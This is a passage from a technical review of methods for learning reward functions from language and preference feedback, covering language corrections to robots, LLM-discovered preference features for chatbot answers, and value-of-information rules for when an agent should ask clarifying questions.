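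Yang and colleagues draw a second comparison from the same remark. The person could have said "move faster" but chose to talk about the stove, so moving away from the stove is probably the bigger improvement. They therefore train the reward function to prefer that change to the changes other remarks would have produced. In simulation, the two comparisons together worked better than either alone.

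Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan, once with typed remarks and once by choosing between pairs of motions. They rated the language method 23.9% higher on average and spent 11.3% less time on each response, typing included. Nine people found typing time-efficient and one found choosing time-efficient, but only six found typing convenient, compared with eight for choosing.

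Yang and colleagues trained the networks on 321 recordings that varied in speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. They acknowledge that the model only handles feedback about objects in its training data. Feedback such as "Keep it level" would still produce a ψ that points in some direction, and the reward function would learn from it. The error would be hard to find because the numbers in φ have no names. A person could at least read and correct a list of conclusions in plain words.

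### A correction for now or for good

Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, studied remarks people make while a robot is moving. The person steers the arm with a joystick, and a system called LILAC uses their words to set what the joystick does. After "tilt down a little bit", for example, pushing the joystick sideways might rotate the gripper. GPT-3 classifies each remark by whether it depends on the objects in the scene. "Towards the blue marker" does, but "to the left" doesn't, so LILAC needs only one example of the latter. Twelve people completed significantly more tasks with LILAC than with a version that accepted no corrections or with a robot that followed the instruction by itself.

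LILAC does not use these corrections to change a reward function. The person presses a button to cancel each correction once it is no longer needed, so the owner of a coffee robot would have to repeat "keep it level" the next morning. LILAC also interprets each remark without the earlier ones, so it can't make sense of "undo that". Cui and colleagues' design is sensible for "to the right", which usually applies only to the present moment. "Not over my laptop" probably applies tomorrow as well, but the grammar of the two remarks doesn't show this difference.

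Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, treat corrections as evidence about lasting preferences. The person pushes the robot, or turns the steering wheel of a simulated car, and says something at the same time. GPT-4o then judges which of the listed features the remark concerns, how much each weight should change, and how confident it is in each change. The system combines these answers with the effect of the push:

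wᵢ ← wᵢ + (σᵢ² ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)

Here ΔΦᵢ is the change in feature i that the push caused, and μᵢ is the change the language model suggests for that feature's weight. The variance σᵢ² is small when the model is confident. A larger Λᵢ keeps the weight closer to its current value. Λᵢ is about 1 for features the remark concerns and about a million for the others, so the weights of those other features hardly change.

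Suppose the push raises a relevant feature by 0.5 and the model outputs a weight increase of 2. If the model's confidence is 0.9, σᵢ² can be about 0.01, and the weight rises by 1.98, almost exactly the model's figure. If its confidence is 0.2, σᵢ² is about 16, and the weight rises by 0.59, close to what the push alone would give.

In a simulated drive past a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with steering corrections alone, 0.30 when the language model only selected the relevant features, and 0.08 with the full method. The paper's summary reports reductions of over 70%, but on a simulated robot arm the error fell by 56%, from 0.102 to 0.044. More precise wording reduced the average error in the driving tests, from 0.28 after "Be careful" to 0.17 after "Steer clear of the cone". Even the vague remark helped, since the average error was 0.51 with no language.

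In these simulations, updating the weights from GPT-4o's suggestions alone worked about as well as the full method. It worked significantly worse with 15 non-expert drivers, who often said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the six features. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. The full method did better because it could use the steering when the words were unclear, and the words when the steering was wrong.

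Even in the language-only version, GPT-4o received information about what the physical correction had changed, and a version without that information did considerably worse. Abi Nader and colleagues also limit each suggested change to five times ΔΦᵢ, the change in feature i due to the correction. A remark about a feature that the correction left unchanged therefore has no effect, however clear it is.

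### Reasons and mixed feelings

People can also explain a choice in words. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a short reason to each choice between two motions. This is meant to prevent errors like that of Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, whose learned reward favoured moving the spoon past the mouth. The choice alone fitted both the right feature and the wrong one, and a reason such as "because it stopped at the mouth" would have pointed to the right one. The reasons significantly reduced the reward's reliance on irrelevant features. Because the same reasons apply in different tasks, the learned reward could transfer to a new task without further training.

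*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) objects to converting remarks into numbers at all, because feedback is often mixed or uncertain and any score for "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" would be arbitrary. It proposes training a language model on the feedback itself. Sumers and colleagues' system can handle some mixed messages because it splits them at punctuation, so "Nice and quick, but I hate it near my laptop" becomes two remarks with separate scores. Uncertainty is harder to handle because a sentiment near zero could mean that the person is either unsure or indifferent.

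*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) mathematically models an agent that never observes its reward and learns only from verbal feedback. It assumes that the agent can already interpret the feedback, the step that causes most of the difficulty for a robot. A robot arm also needs some way to compare possible motions, and named features with weights let a person check how it does so.

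### Complaints about something the robot can't measure

All the methods that update weights in this way can attribute feedback to the wrong feature when the right one is missing. Suppose the coffee robot measures only path length and time over the laptop, and both weights start at 0. It makes motion A, which goes round the laptop but spills the coffee, and the owner says "Not good". Motion A is 1.0 metre long and spends no time over the laptop, so the update changes only the weight on length, which drops to −5 with the variances used earlier.

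Motion C, the short route over the laptop, now scores −4, while A scores −5 and B, the motion the owner wants, scores −7. So after a complaint about spilt coffee, the robot carries the mug over the laptop. If the owner objects to that too, the laptop weight falls to −8, C drops to −20, and the robot goes back to A and spills the coffee. More complaints about A only lower the weight on length, which reduces B's score more than A's because B is longer.

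A descriptive remark such as "Keep it level" does less damage, because it matches none of the robot's features and the literal learner would ignore it. But a language model that has to choose from the list of features might pick the closest one, and the system would then adjust that feature's weight with some confidence.

Bobu and colleagues reduce this kind of damage for physical corrections by having the robot learn less from corrections that no weights explain well. Something similar could work for remarks. Without a tilt feature, the robot can't distinguish motion B from motion D, which follows the same route but with the mug tipped, so no weights can explain both praise for B and a complaint about D. Sumers and colleagues keep the noise variance fixed, but a learner that raised it after such contradictions would make smaller updates and could warn that something is missing. Bobu and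 colleagues caution that the more rewards a robot can represent, the more input it needs to detect that something is missing.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, a system that can also add the missing feature. GPT-4o first checks whether the existing features cover a correction. If they don't, it names a new one and writes code to measure it. It then infers the purpose behind the correction and broadens features to match, for example from laptops to all electronics. Finally, it checks each feature and removes any that no longer seem relevant. In seven navigation tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. Asking GPT-4o to rewrite the whole feature list in one step gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

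Twelve people also gave FLEX five corrections in a row, and rated it significantly better at understanding their intent than a version of ALGAE that could only add features. They saw the robot's motion next to the motion they were supposed to teach, which makes a missing feature much easier to describe. Without that comparison, people may complain about the wrong thing, and if they say only "Not good", GPT-4o has to guess what is missing.

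FLEX can add tilt as a feature after a person says "you're spilling it", but it needs demonstrations to learn how much tilt matters. QuickLAP can learn a weight from a remark, but only for a feature an engineer has already defined. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest also using language models to generate features, which would let one remark both add tilt and start to set its weight.

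## The view that features should be drawn from people's choices

On this view, features should come from the options people choose between, because whatever decided the choice must be a difference between them. Suppose the coffee robot's owner watches two recordings and picks the one with the level mug. The owner hasn't mentioned tilt and may not know that it decided the choice. A language model can name the differences and rate each option on them, and the choices then determine the weights, so nobody has to write an instruction or comment on a mistake.

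This approach needs many recorded choices, and the largest collections are of choices between texts. Developers show people two answers from a chatbot, ask which is better, and train a reward function on the results. The reward function is usually a large neural network fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, and even its builders can't easily tell what it rewards. Most research on this view therefore deals with chatbot answers, and much of it is meant to find out which features people's choices reflect.

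### Rating answers on a hand-picked list

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, still picked the features themselves. They listed 13, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and added the length of the answer. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 on each of the 13. For readability, 1 meant very difficult to read and 10 very easy. Go and colleagues put the ratings on a common scale and used logistic regression to fit

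P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(λ·(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Here r(y) is the list of feature values for answer y, λ is the list of feature weights, and σ is the sigmoid function. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward. It has only 14 weights to learn, while the ordinary preference model it was compared with has three billion parameters.

They used two collections of choices. HH-RLHF contains people's choices between answers from an AI assistant, and SHP ranks replies to posts on Reddit. In one test, each preference model picked the best of 16 answers written by a small language model. Claude 2, standing in for human judges, then compared the pick with a random answer from the same set. The picks won this often:

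| Preference model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Features rated by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Features rated by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary model built on Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The feature-based models were also harder to exploit. Go and colleagues trained preference models to imitate a separate "gold" model, then used each to pick answers from larger and larger sets. On the Reddit data, the ordinary model's average scores soon had almost no correlation with the gold model's (a rank correlation of 0.06), while the correlation was 0.93 for the model that used features rated by Flan-T5.

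The evidence is weaker that splitting preference into features caused the improvement. When Flan-T5 rated only helpfulness, the responses chosen by its ratings on HH-RLHF won 70.7% of the time, against 74.2% with all 14 features, a gap about the size of the standard error. Go and colleagues suggest that a general language model already contains a good deal of information about helpful answers, while the ordinary preference model had to learn it from a fairly small dataset.

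### Letting a model propose the list

Go and colleagues proposed that language models might discover the features as well as rate them. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that discovers features without using data on which answer won a comparison. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes features that set that text apart. Each feature is a statement that is true or false of any text. The system groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and drops any that are true of fewer than 5% of the texts.

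It then builds the final list one feature at a time. At each step it adds the feature that most reduces

PPL(D | φ) = (1/N) Σ PPL(xₙ | φ(xₙ))

where D is the collection of N texts and φ(xₙ) lists the features that are true of text xₙ. PPL stands for perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. The best list is thus the one that would help a model most in reconstructing the texts.

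Bravansky and colleagues ran this on 1,000 preferred answers from each of the two collections that Go and colleagues had used. GPT-4 then rated answers from 1 to 10 on the resulting features, and the team fitted weights to people's choices. They compared the share of choices each list predicted correctly:

| Features | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by Go and colleagues | 68.9% | 65.9% |
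| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 67.9% |

Bravansky and colleagues conclude that their features match the experts'. This holds on the Reddit data, but on HH-RLHF even 50 automatic features predicted slightly less well than 14 hand-picked ones.

The selection rule probably explains part of the shortfall, because it favours features that describe a text well, whether or not people base their choices on them. For example, the colour of the desk would help reconstruct a description of the coffee robot's workplace, but no owner chooses between the robot's motions on that basis. Bravansky and colleagues see an advantage in leaving out human ratings at this stage, since it keeps the raters' biases out of the list of features. Those biases can still enter through the weights.

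### Features in the difference between two answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for features in the differences between paired answers. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and subtract one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features from which it can rebuild each difference, using only about four for a typical pair. Because it can use so few at once, each feature tends to represent one recognisable kind of difference, such as emojis or a refusal to answer.

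This step doesn't use people's choices. Movva and colleagues call the results measurable preferences, because a dataset can show a preference only on features that vary within its pairs. For the same reason, the owner's choice between motions A and B shows nothing about the owner's preferences regarding the laptop.

To name a feature, the system shows GPT-5 five pairs in which it is strong and asks what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then receives the name alone and judges, for 300 new pairs, which answer has more of the feature. The name survives if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. Only then do the choices come in, through a separate regression for each feature:

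P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here zⱼ is the value of feature j, βⱼ is its weight, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Controlling for length is sensible because people often favour longer answers, so any feature common in long answers would otherwise seem to be preferred.

Across seven datasets, the sparse features achieved on average 67% of a neural reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons the system had never seen, which annotators had written for 5,000 of their own choices. A language model matched the written reason to at least one of the pair's active features in 60.4% of cases, and to at least one of four randomly picked inactive features in 33.3%. The 33.3% match rate suggests that a few general features can easily fit almost any explanation.

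The names led to the discovery of a safety problem on LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 choices in which this pattern was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its performance on other tests did not decline.

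They also found that people can share a feature but disagree about its weight. In one dataset, most annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting a personal weight for this feature, using at most 16 conversations per person, slightly improved predictions of further choices. A developer could personalise formatting this way without personalising political features.

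### Features of model judges

Language models now make many of these choices in place of people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compares several ways of extracting 32 features, using judgments by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers. Principal components are the directions in which a set of data varies most. In the table's last column, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction of a judge's choices.

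| Where the features came from | Features with a valid name | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Principal components of a network trained on the judgements | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Sparse autoencoder on that network | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The features that people could interpret predicted the judges' choices much less well than the ones they couldn't, so a list of 18 clearly named features may accurately capture only the part of a preference that is easy to describe.

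The readable features still revealed differences that nobody had thought to test for. All three models favoured answers that relied on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to favour answers that embraced uncertainty. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 favoured advice to file lawsuits or install surveillance equipment less than the site's users did.

### Asking a model why people chose

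In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used a more direct method. They gave GPT-4o a user's question, two answers and the user's choice, and asked for the most likely reasons for the choice. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different labels for 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, an earlier version of LMArena's data. It then merged the labels into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity appeared in 48% of the choices, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

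Vodrahalli and colleagues call the 21 categories a canonical basis and report that they capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences. But that figure is the share of the 4,469 labels that fall into the 21 categories, which is a much weaker result. "Clarity" could apply to half of all choices and still be little help in predicting the next one, particularly if both answers are clear. The categories have frequencies but no fitted weights. The 1% threshold also discards rare reasons, even those that matter a lot when they come up.

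Fifty people checked GPT-4o's reasons. Each looked at 20 choices made by someone else and ticked the reasons that seemed to explain each choice. The options included the reason GPT-4o had given for that choice, reasons from other choices, and "other reason(s)". Raters ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's reasons are plausible, but both the raters and GPT-4o were explaining someone else's choice, and that person may have had a different reason.

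The categories have uses that don't depend on the 89% figure. GPT-4 ranked first overall, but ranking chatbots on each category separately put it third for conciseness, behind GPT-3.5. Training a model on the choices labelled "concise" shortened its answers by 60%. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, where GPT-4o inferred the reasons for choices from a fixed list of 25 features. They found that repeated rounds of training made a chatbot favour a few popular features, and they used the inferred reasons to keep the original mix of features.

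### Why choices alone do not settle the features

A system can also learn features from choices without naming them. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) used many users' choices to learn a small set of base reward functions, and modelled each user's reward as a weighted sum of them. About ten choices from a new user were enough to estimate that user's weights. In a test, real people preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

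If the only aim is to please the user, names may seem unnecessary. Without them, however, nothing in the choices fixes what the individual features are. Let Λ hold the users' weights and Φ the values of the features. As Shenfeld and colleagues note, for any invertible matrix R,

ΛᵀΦ = (ΛᵀR⁻¹)(RΦ)

The right-hand side uses different features and different weights, and produces exactly the same scores.

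In the mug example without the laptop, the true reward is −1 × length − 0.5 × tilt. The same reward can be written as −0.75u − 0.25v, where u = length + tilt and v = length − tilt. Motion A has length 1.0 and tilt 4, so u = 5 and v = −3, and its score is −3.75 + 0.75 = −3.0, as before. Motion B again scores −1.4. Every motion keeps its score, so no number of choices, from any number of owners, could show that the features are length and tilt. Selecting those two requires something besides the choices. A sparse autoencoder uses the assumption that few features differ at once, and a language model can use information about which quantities people talk about.

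### From Weights to Words

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a language model for exactly this purpose. They give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that the student liked the small classes and would ignore the fact that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a statistical model that represents both facts can't tell them apart from one choice. Their method turns a language model's sense of a reasonable explanation into directions in an embedding. It has five stages:

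1. Sample 100 pairs of options, ranging from similar pairs to very different ones.
2. Ask a language model for five reasons to choose each option in a pair.
3. Merge the reasons into about 50 themes, and condense these into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends.
4. Have the model judge, for many pairs, which option is higher on each dimension, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the judgements. This gives each option a a score sₖ(a) on dimension k.
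5. Find the direction vₖ in the embedding that best reproduces those scores.

The last stage solves

vₖ = argmin over v of Σ (sₖ(a) − v·φ(a))² + αₖ‖v‖²

where φ(a) is the option's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and the second term discourages extreme values of v. Scoring a new option then takes a single multiplication and no further questions to the language model.

For films, the dimensions included emotional depth, action intensity and humour. For moral dilemmas, they included moral integrity, efficiency and privacy, which ran from "public" to "private". The model generates reasons for both sides of every pair, and none of the five stages uses human choices. The system uses people's choices only later, to fit each person's weights.

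### Turning edits into a prior

Let θ be the list of a person's weights on the dimensions. For choice t, let uₜ be the difference between the two options on each dimension, and let yₜ be 1 if the person picked the first option and 0 otherwise. The system finds the θ that minimises

−Σ log σ((2yₜ − 1) uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is small when θ makes the person's choices probable, and the second penalizes large weights. The third pulls θ towards θ̄, a prior guess built from the person's edits. If μ is zero, the edits have no effect.

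After each choice, the screen shows what the system would infer about the three dimensions on which the options differ most, relative to each dimension's usual range. A typical inference is "You prioritize moral integrity". Each inference has one of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love". In one version of the interface, people can only affirm or remove each inference, while in the other they can change its level.

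Each level corresponds to a number, and the prior for a dimension is the average of these numbers over the choices in which that dimension appeared. Suppose the levels count as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and action intensity appears in four choices. Someone who settles on "love" once, "like" twice and "indifferent" once gets a prior of (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1. Removing an inference counts as zero. In the simpler interface, someone who hates action films can delete "You love action intensity" but can't replace it with the opposite. The system then rescales θ̄ to match the overall size of the weights it would fit from choices alone, so that μ sets how much to trust the edits relative to the choices.

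### Two preregistered experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who picked films. Each person made 20 choices, in one of three groups: no edits, affirm or remove, and change the level. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out one choice at a time and predicted it from the other 19. The differences are in percentage points:

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
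|---|---|---|
| Discovered dimensions against random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Affirm or remove against no edits | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the level against no edits | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The edits therefore helped in three of four conditions, on top of the benefit from the discovered dimensions.

Random directions are a weak baseline, since most of them correspond to nothing a person would care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared their dimensions with the same number of principal components, which need no language model. The discovered dimensions predicted better on dilemmas and about equally well on films, where their names made the model readable but not more accurate.

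The gains from editing also depend on tuning. For the figures in the table, the researchers chose λ, μ and the spacing of the levels using some participants and tested them on others. With the values the website used during the experiment, the gains were 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was significant. Those values gave the edits too much influence. For a new subject, the researchers recommend a pilot with about 50 people to choose μ.

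Edits helped most when the system had seen few choices, and their advantage shrank as it saw more. This is encouraging for household robots, because owners won't want to make 20 comparisons before the robot does its first task.

### Profiles that people prefer but that predict no better

At the end of the session, participants in the editing groups compared two profiles of their preferences, one that used their edits and one that didn't. They also rated how accurately each predicted their choice between another pair of options. In all four conditions they preferred the edited profile and rated its predictions as more accurate, even in the film condition where affirming and removing inferences had not improved accuracy. Their preference for the edited profile was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas.

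Endorsement and accuracy diverged in more than that one condition. Participants saw profiles built with the website's settings. With those settings, accuracy did not improve significantly in three of the four editing conditions, but people preferred the edited profile in those three as well.

One likely reason is that they recognised statements they had approved a few minutes earlier. Another is that people may approve a description of the tastes they would like to have. If a viewer agrees that they love emotional depth but keeps picking action films, their stated taste and their choices conflict, and it isn't obvious that the choices deserve more weight. A designer has to decide which the reward function should follow. The experiments do, however, rule out using a person's approval of a feature list as a test of whether it predicts their choices.

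### The result for chatbot answers

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their five stages to wines and chatbot answers, but did not test these results on people. The dimensions covered between 14% and 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers.

The 6% figure is a share of the variation in embeddings, so the dimensions may explain a different share of people's choices. An answer's embedding also reflects its subject, which mostly has nothing to do with which answer is better. Still, the variety of chatbot answers doesn't fully explain the low figure. For chatbot answers, the dimensions covered 14% as much variation as the same number of principal components, compared with about half as much in the other three domains. The dimensions for chatbot answers also overlapped more, and include both "actionability" and "practicality", and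 both "conciseness" and "efficiency". The method therefore has its weakest support for chatbot answers, the domain where developers collect the most choices.

### What the weight on a readable feature means

Go and colleagues' results give a good reason not to treat a feature's weight as a measure of what people want. Readability had a weight of +0.184 when GPT-3.5 rated the answers in HH-RLHF, but −0.120 when Flan-T5 rated the same answers using the same description of readability. The people and their choices were the same in both cases. Most of the ratings rise and fall together, so the regression can shift weight from one feature to another and predict almost as well.

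In a more misleading case, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points in one dataset. About three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that people had asked about something else and found sustainability irrelevant. A chatbot trained on these choices could still learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it.

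Movva and colleagues state that their weights describe correlations, which may not be causal. Their regressions hold length constant but estimate each feature separately, so a feature's weight can include the effect of anything that usually accompanies it. More controls would help only with attributes that someone has thought to measure.

The mug example suggests a better test. Motions B and D differ only in tilt, so a choice between them depends only on tilt. Chatbot answers rarely differ in just one way, but a developer could have a language model rewrite an answer to change a single attribute, then ask people to choose between the two versions. The developer would also need to check the model's rewrites, since asking for more detail usually makes an answer longer too.

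### Biases of the model that supplies the names

In *From Weights to Words*, a single language model, Qwen3-32B, proposes the reasons, condenses them into dimensions and scores the options. A consideration the model never proposes can't become a dimension. If its scores for moral integrity reflect an unusual interpretation of the term, the fitted direction will measure that interpretation but still be labelled "moral integrity". Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit the model's biases, and they did not check the dimensions against an independent list.

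The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the most likely "stylistic" reasons behind each choice, which may partly explain why clarity and thoroughness came out ahead of accuracy. If someone picked an answer because it was correct, the data could easily attribute that choice to clear writing.

A second model is a less useful check if it shares the first one's tendencies. Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5.1 name the features and GPT-5 mini test the names, although GPT-5.1 was also one of the judges under study. A sparse autoencoder offers some protection, because it finds a pattern before any model names it, and a poor name can fail the test. In their main analysis, 14 of the 32 features had no name that passed. Those patterns may still influence the judges, but they don't appear on the readable list.

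## The view that the agent should ask

The coffee robot's owner is usually within earshot, so the robot could ask, "Do you mind if the mug tips on the way?" instead of guessing whether tilt matters or waiting for a demonstration that happens to reveal it.

One answer can settle what other evidence leaves open. If the owner always sits behind the laptop, recorded motions can't show which of the two the robot should avoid, however many there are, but the owner can say which in a sentence. The robot can also ask about cases the demonstrations didn't test, such as a laptop that was always out of the arm's reach. Asking can also correct excessive caution, which people rarely complain about. If the robot always takes motion B, the longer route with the mug level, nothing goes wrong and the owner has no reason to comment. An owner whose mug has a lid would then wait longer for coffee every morning,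 and the robot would never learn that it could take the shorter route.

But a robot that asked about everything would be exhausting, so it needs some way to decide which questions are worth the interruption.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot must choose between motion A, which is 1.0 metre long and tips the mug by forty degrees, and motion B, which is 1.4 metres long and keeps it level. It thinks there is a probability of 0.3 that the owner cares about tilt, with the weight of −0.5 used earlier, and 0.7 that the owner doesn't care at all. If tilt matters, A scores 1.6 less than B. If it doesn't, B scores 0.4 less than A. Compared with a robot that knew the answer, the expected losses are:

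Choosing A: 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48

Choosing B: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

If the robot doesn't ask, it should choose B, even though tilt probably doesn't matter. A truthful answer would remove the remaining loss of 0.28, so the question is worth at most as much as saving 28 centimetres of travel. If the interruption would bother the owner more than that, the robot should take B without asking.

The general formula for the value of information is

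VoI(q) = E[ max over a of EU(a | y) ] − max over a of EU(a)

where y is the answer to question q, a is a motion, EU is its expected score, and the outer expectation runs over possible answers. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this to language-model agents. It subtracts a cost for each question, asks the one with the highest net value, and stops when no question has a positive one.

The value of a question, before subtracting any penalty for asking it, is never negative if the available motions stay the same, because the robot can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* and point out that the value is zero if the agent would act the same way after every answer. People may follow a similar rule. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's clarifying questions with the same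 quantity, which it calls expected regret, and proposes that people ask when their best available action risks a substantial loss.

### Why uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask

Many systems ask when they are unsure, as PLGA does when its explanations have similar confidence scores. *CLAIM* (2026) generates several questions and selects the one whose simulated answer most reduces the entropy of the model's possible responses. The mug example shows how uncertainty and value can come apart:

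| Probability that tilt matters | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Value of asking | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

The robot is equally uncertain at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, but the question is worth four times as much at 0.1. It is worth most at 0.2, where A and B have the same expected loss, and less at 0.5, where uncertainty is greatest.

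A robot can also be very unsure about something that doesn't affect its choice. Suppose it knows that tilt matters but can't tell whether the weight is −0.5 or −5. B beats A either way, so asking how much tilt matters would waste the owner's time. The question might become worth asking if a new route were much shorter but involved a slight tilt.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two reasons for asking in a system called REVOIR. A language model proposes hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It also drafts several questions, simulates an answer to each under every hypothesis, and estimates how much the answers would improve its next action. REVOIR asks a question only if the improvement outweighs the effort of reading and answering it. A second version has the same parts but scores each question by how much it reduces uncertainty.

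When tested on ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model, REVOIR's rule helped mainly by asking fewer questions. REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55, after an average of 5.6 questions, while the version that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked up to nine and never passed 0.54. The difference in correctness is small, but the room for improvement was also small, since the model scored 0.49 without asking anything and 0.62 when given the right answer to paraphrase.

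The result on household tasks is closer to the coffee robot's problem. An agent in a text-based simulation had to prepare meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. Language models simulated the users in both experiments, so the results don't show how real people would react.

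Sometimes it is better to act and let the user object. When users in the factual test could correct an answer, REVOIR relied on those corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. This approach suits mistakes that are easy to undo. After motion B, the user can say "You can take the shorter route", but a correction after motion A comes too late to keep the desk dry.

### Early systems for asking

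Three systems from 2023 and 2024 established the main ways of using a language model to ask people about their preferences. The systems are now mostly of historical interest, though later work still borrows from them.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to interview people. Depending on the experimental condition, GPT-4 asked people to judge invented examples, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. The study had 388 participants across all the methods it compared. The topics were which articles people would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, and which email addresses a website should accept. After five minutes, GPT-4 used the conversation to predict each person's judgements on new cases.

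On all three topics, GPT-4 made better predictions from users' answers to yes-or-no questions than from a paragraph they wrote, although the study had too few participants to establish this for the moral topic. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph. The system kept no list of features or weights, so GPT-4 had to interpret the whole conversation again for each prediction.

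Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave the language model a narrower job. GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. A Bayesian model then tracked a probability distribution over the reader's feature weights θ. It considered pairs of imaginary articles, each with two of the features, and chose the pair with the highest expected information gain:

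EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

Here H is entropy and y is the reader's choice. GPT-4 turned the chosen pair into a question with examples, and the reader's answer updated the distribution.

In a test with about 40 people per method, this predicted choices between real articles better than comparisons chosen by GPT-4 did. Keeping explicit weights also helped, since the Bayesian model made better predictions than GPT-4 did from the same answers. But the selection rule has the weakness, described above, of rewarding any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even one that would not change which article the system recommends.

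*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used questions to choose between plans. Suppose a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model drafts four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model assigns a probability to each. The robot keeps every option above a threshold, acts if only one remains, and otherwise asks the person to choose. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would ask if the plastic bowl had a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.35.

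Ren and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction. They collected 400 scenarios with known right answers and recorded how much probability the model gave each right answer. They then set the threshold low enough to keep the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 85%. If new scenarios resemble the old ones and the person answers accurately, the robot will choose correctly at least that often, except for a small chance that the 400 scenarios were unrepresentative. In tests, the robot needed 10% to 24% less help than it did with the other methods they tested.

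This guarantee covers how often the robot makes mistakes but not how serious they are. A robot that puts a metal bowl in the microwave 5% of the time has the same success rate as one that picks the wrong napkin 5% of the time, though asking about the bowl is far more important.

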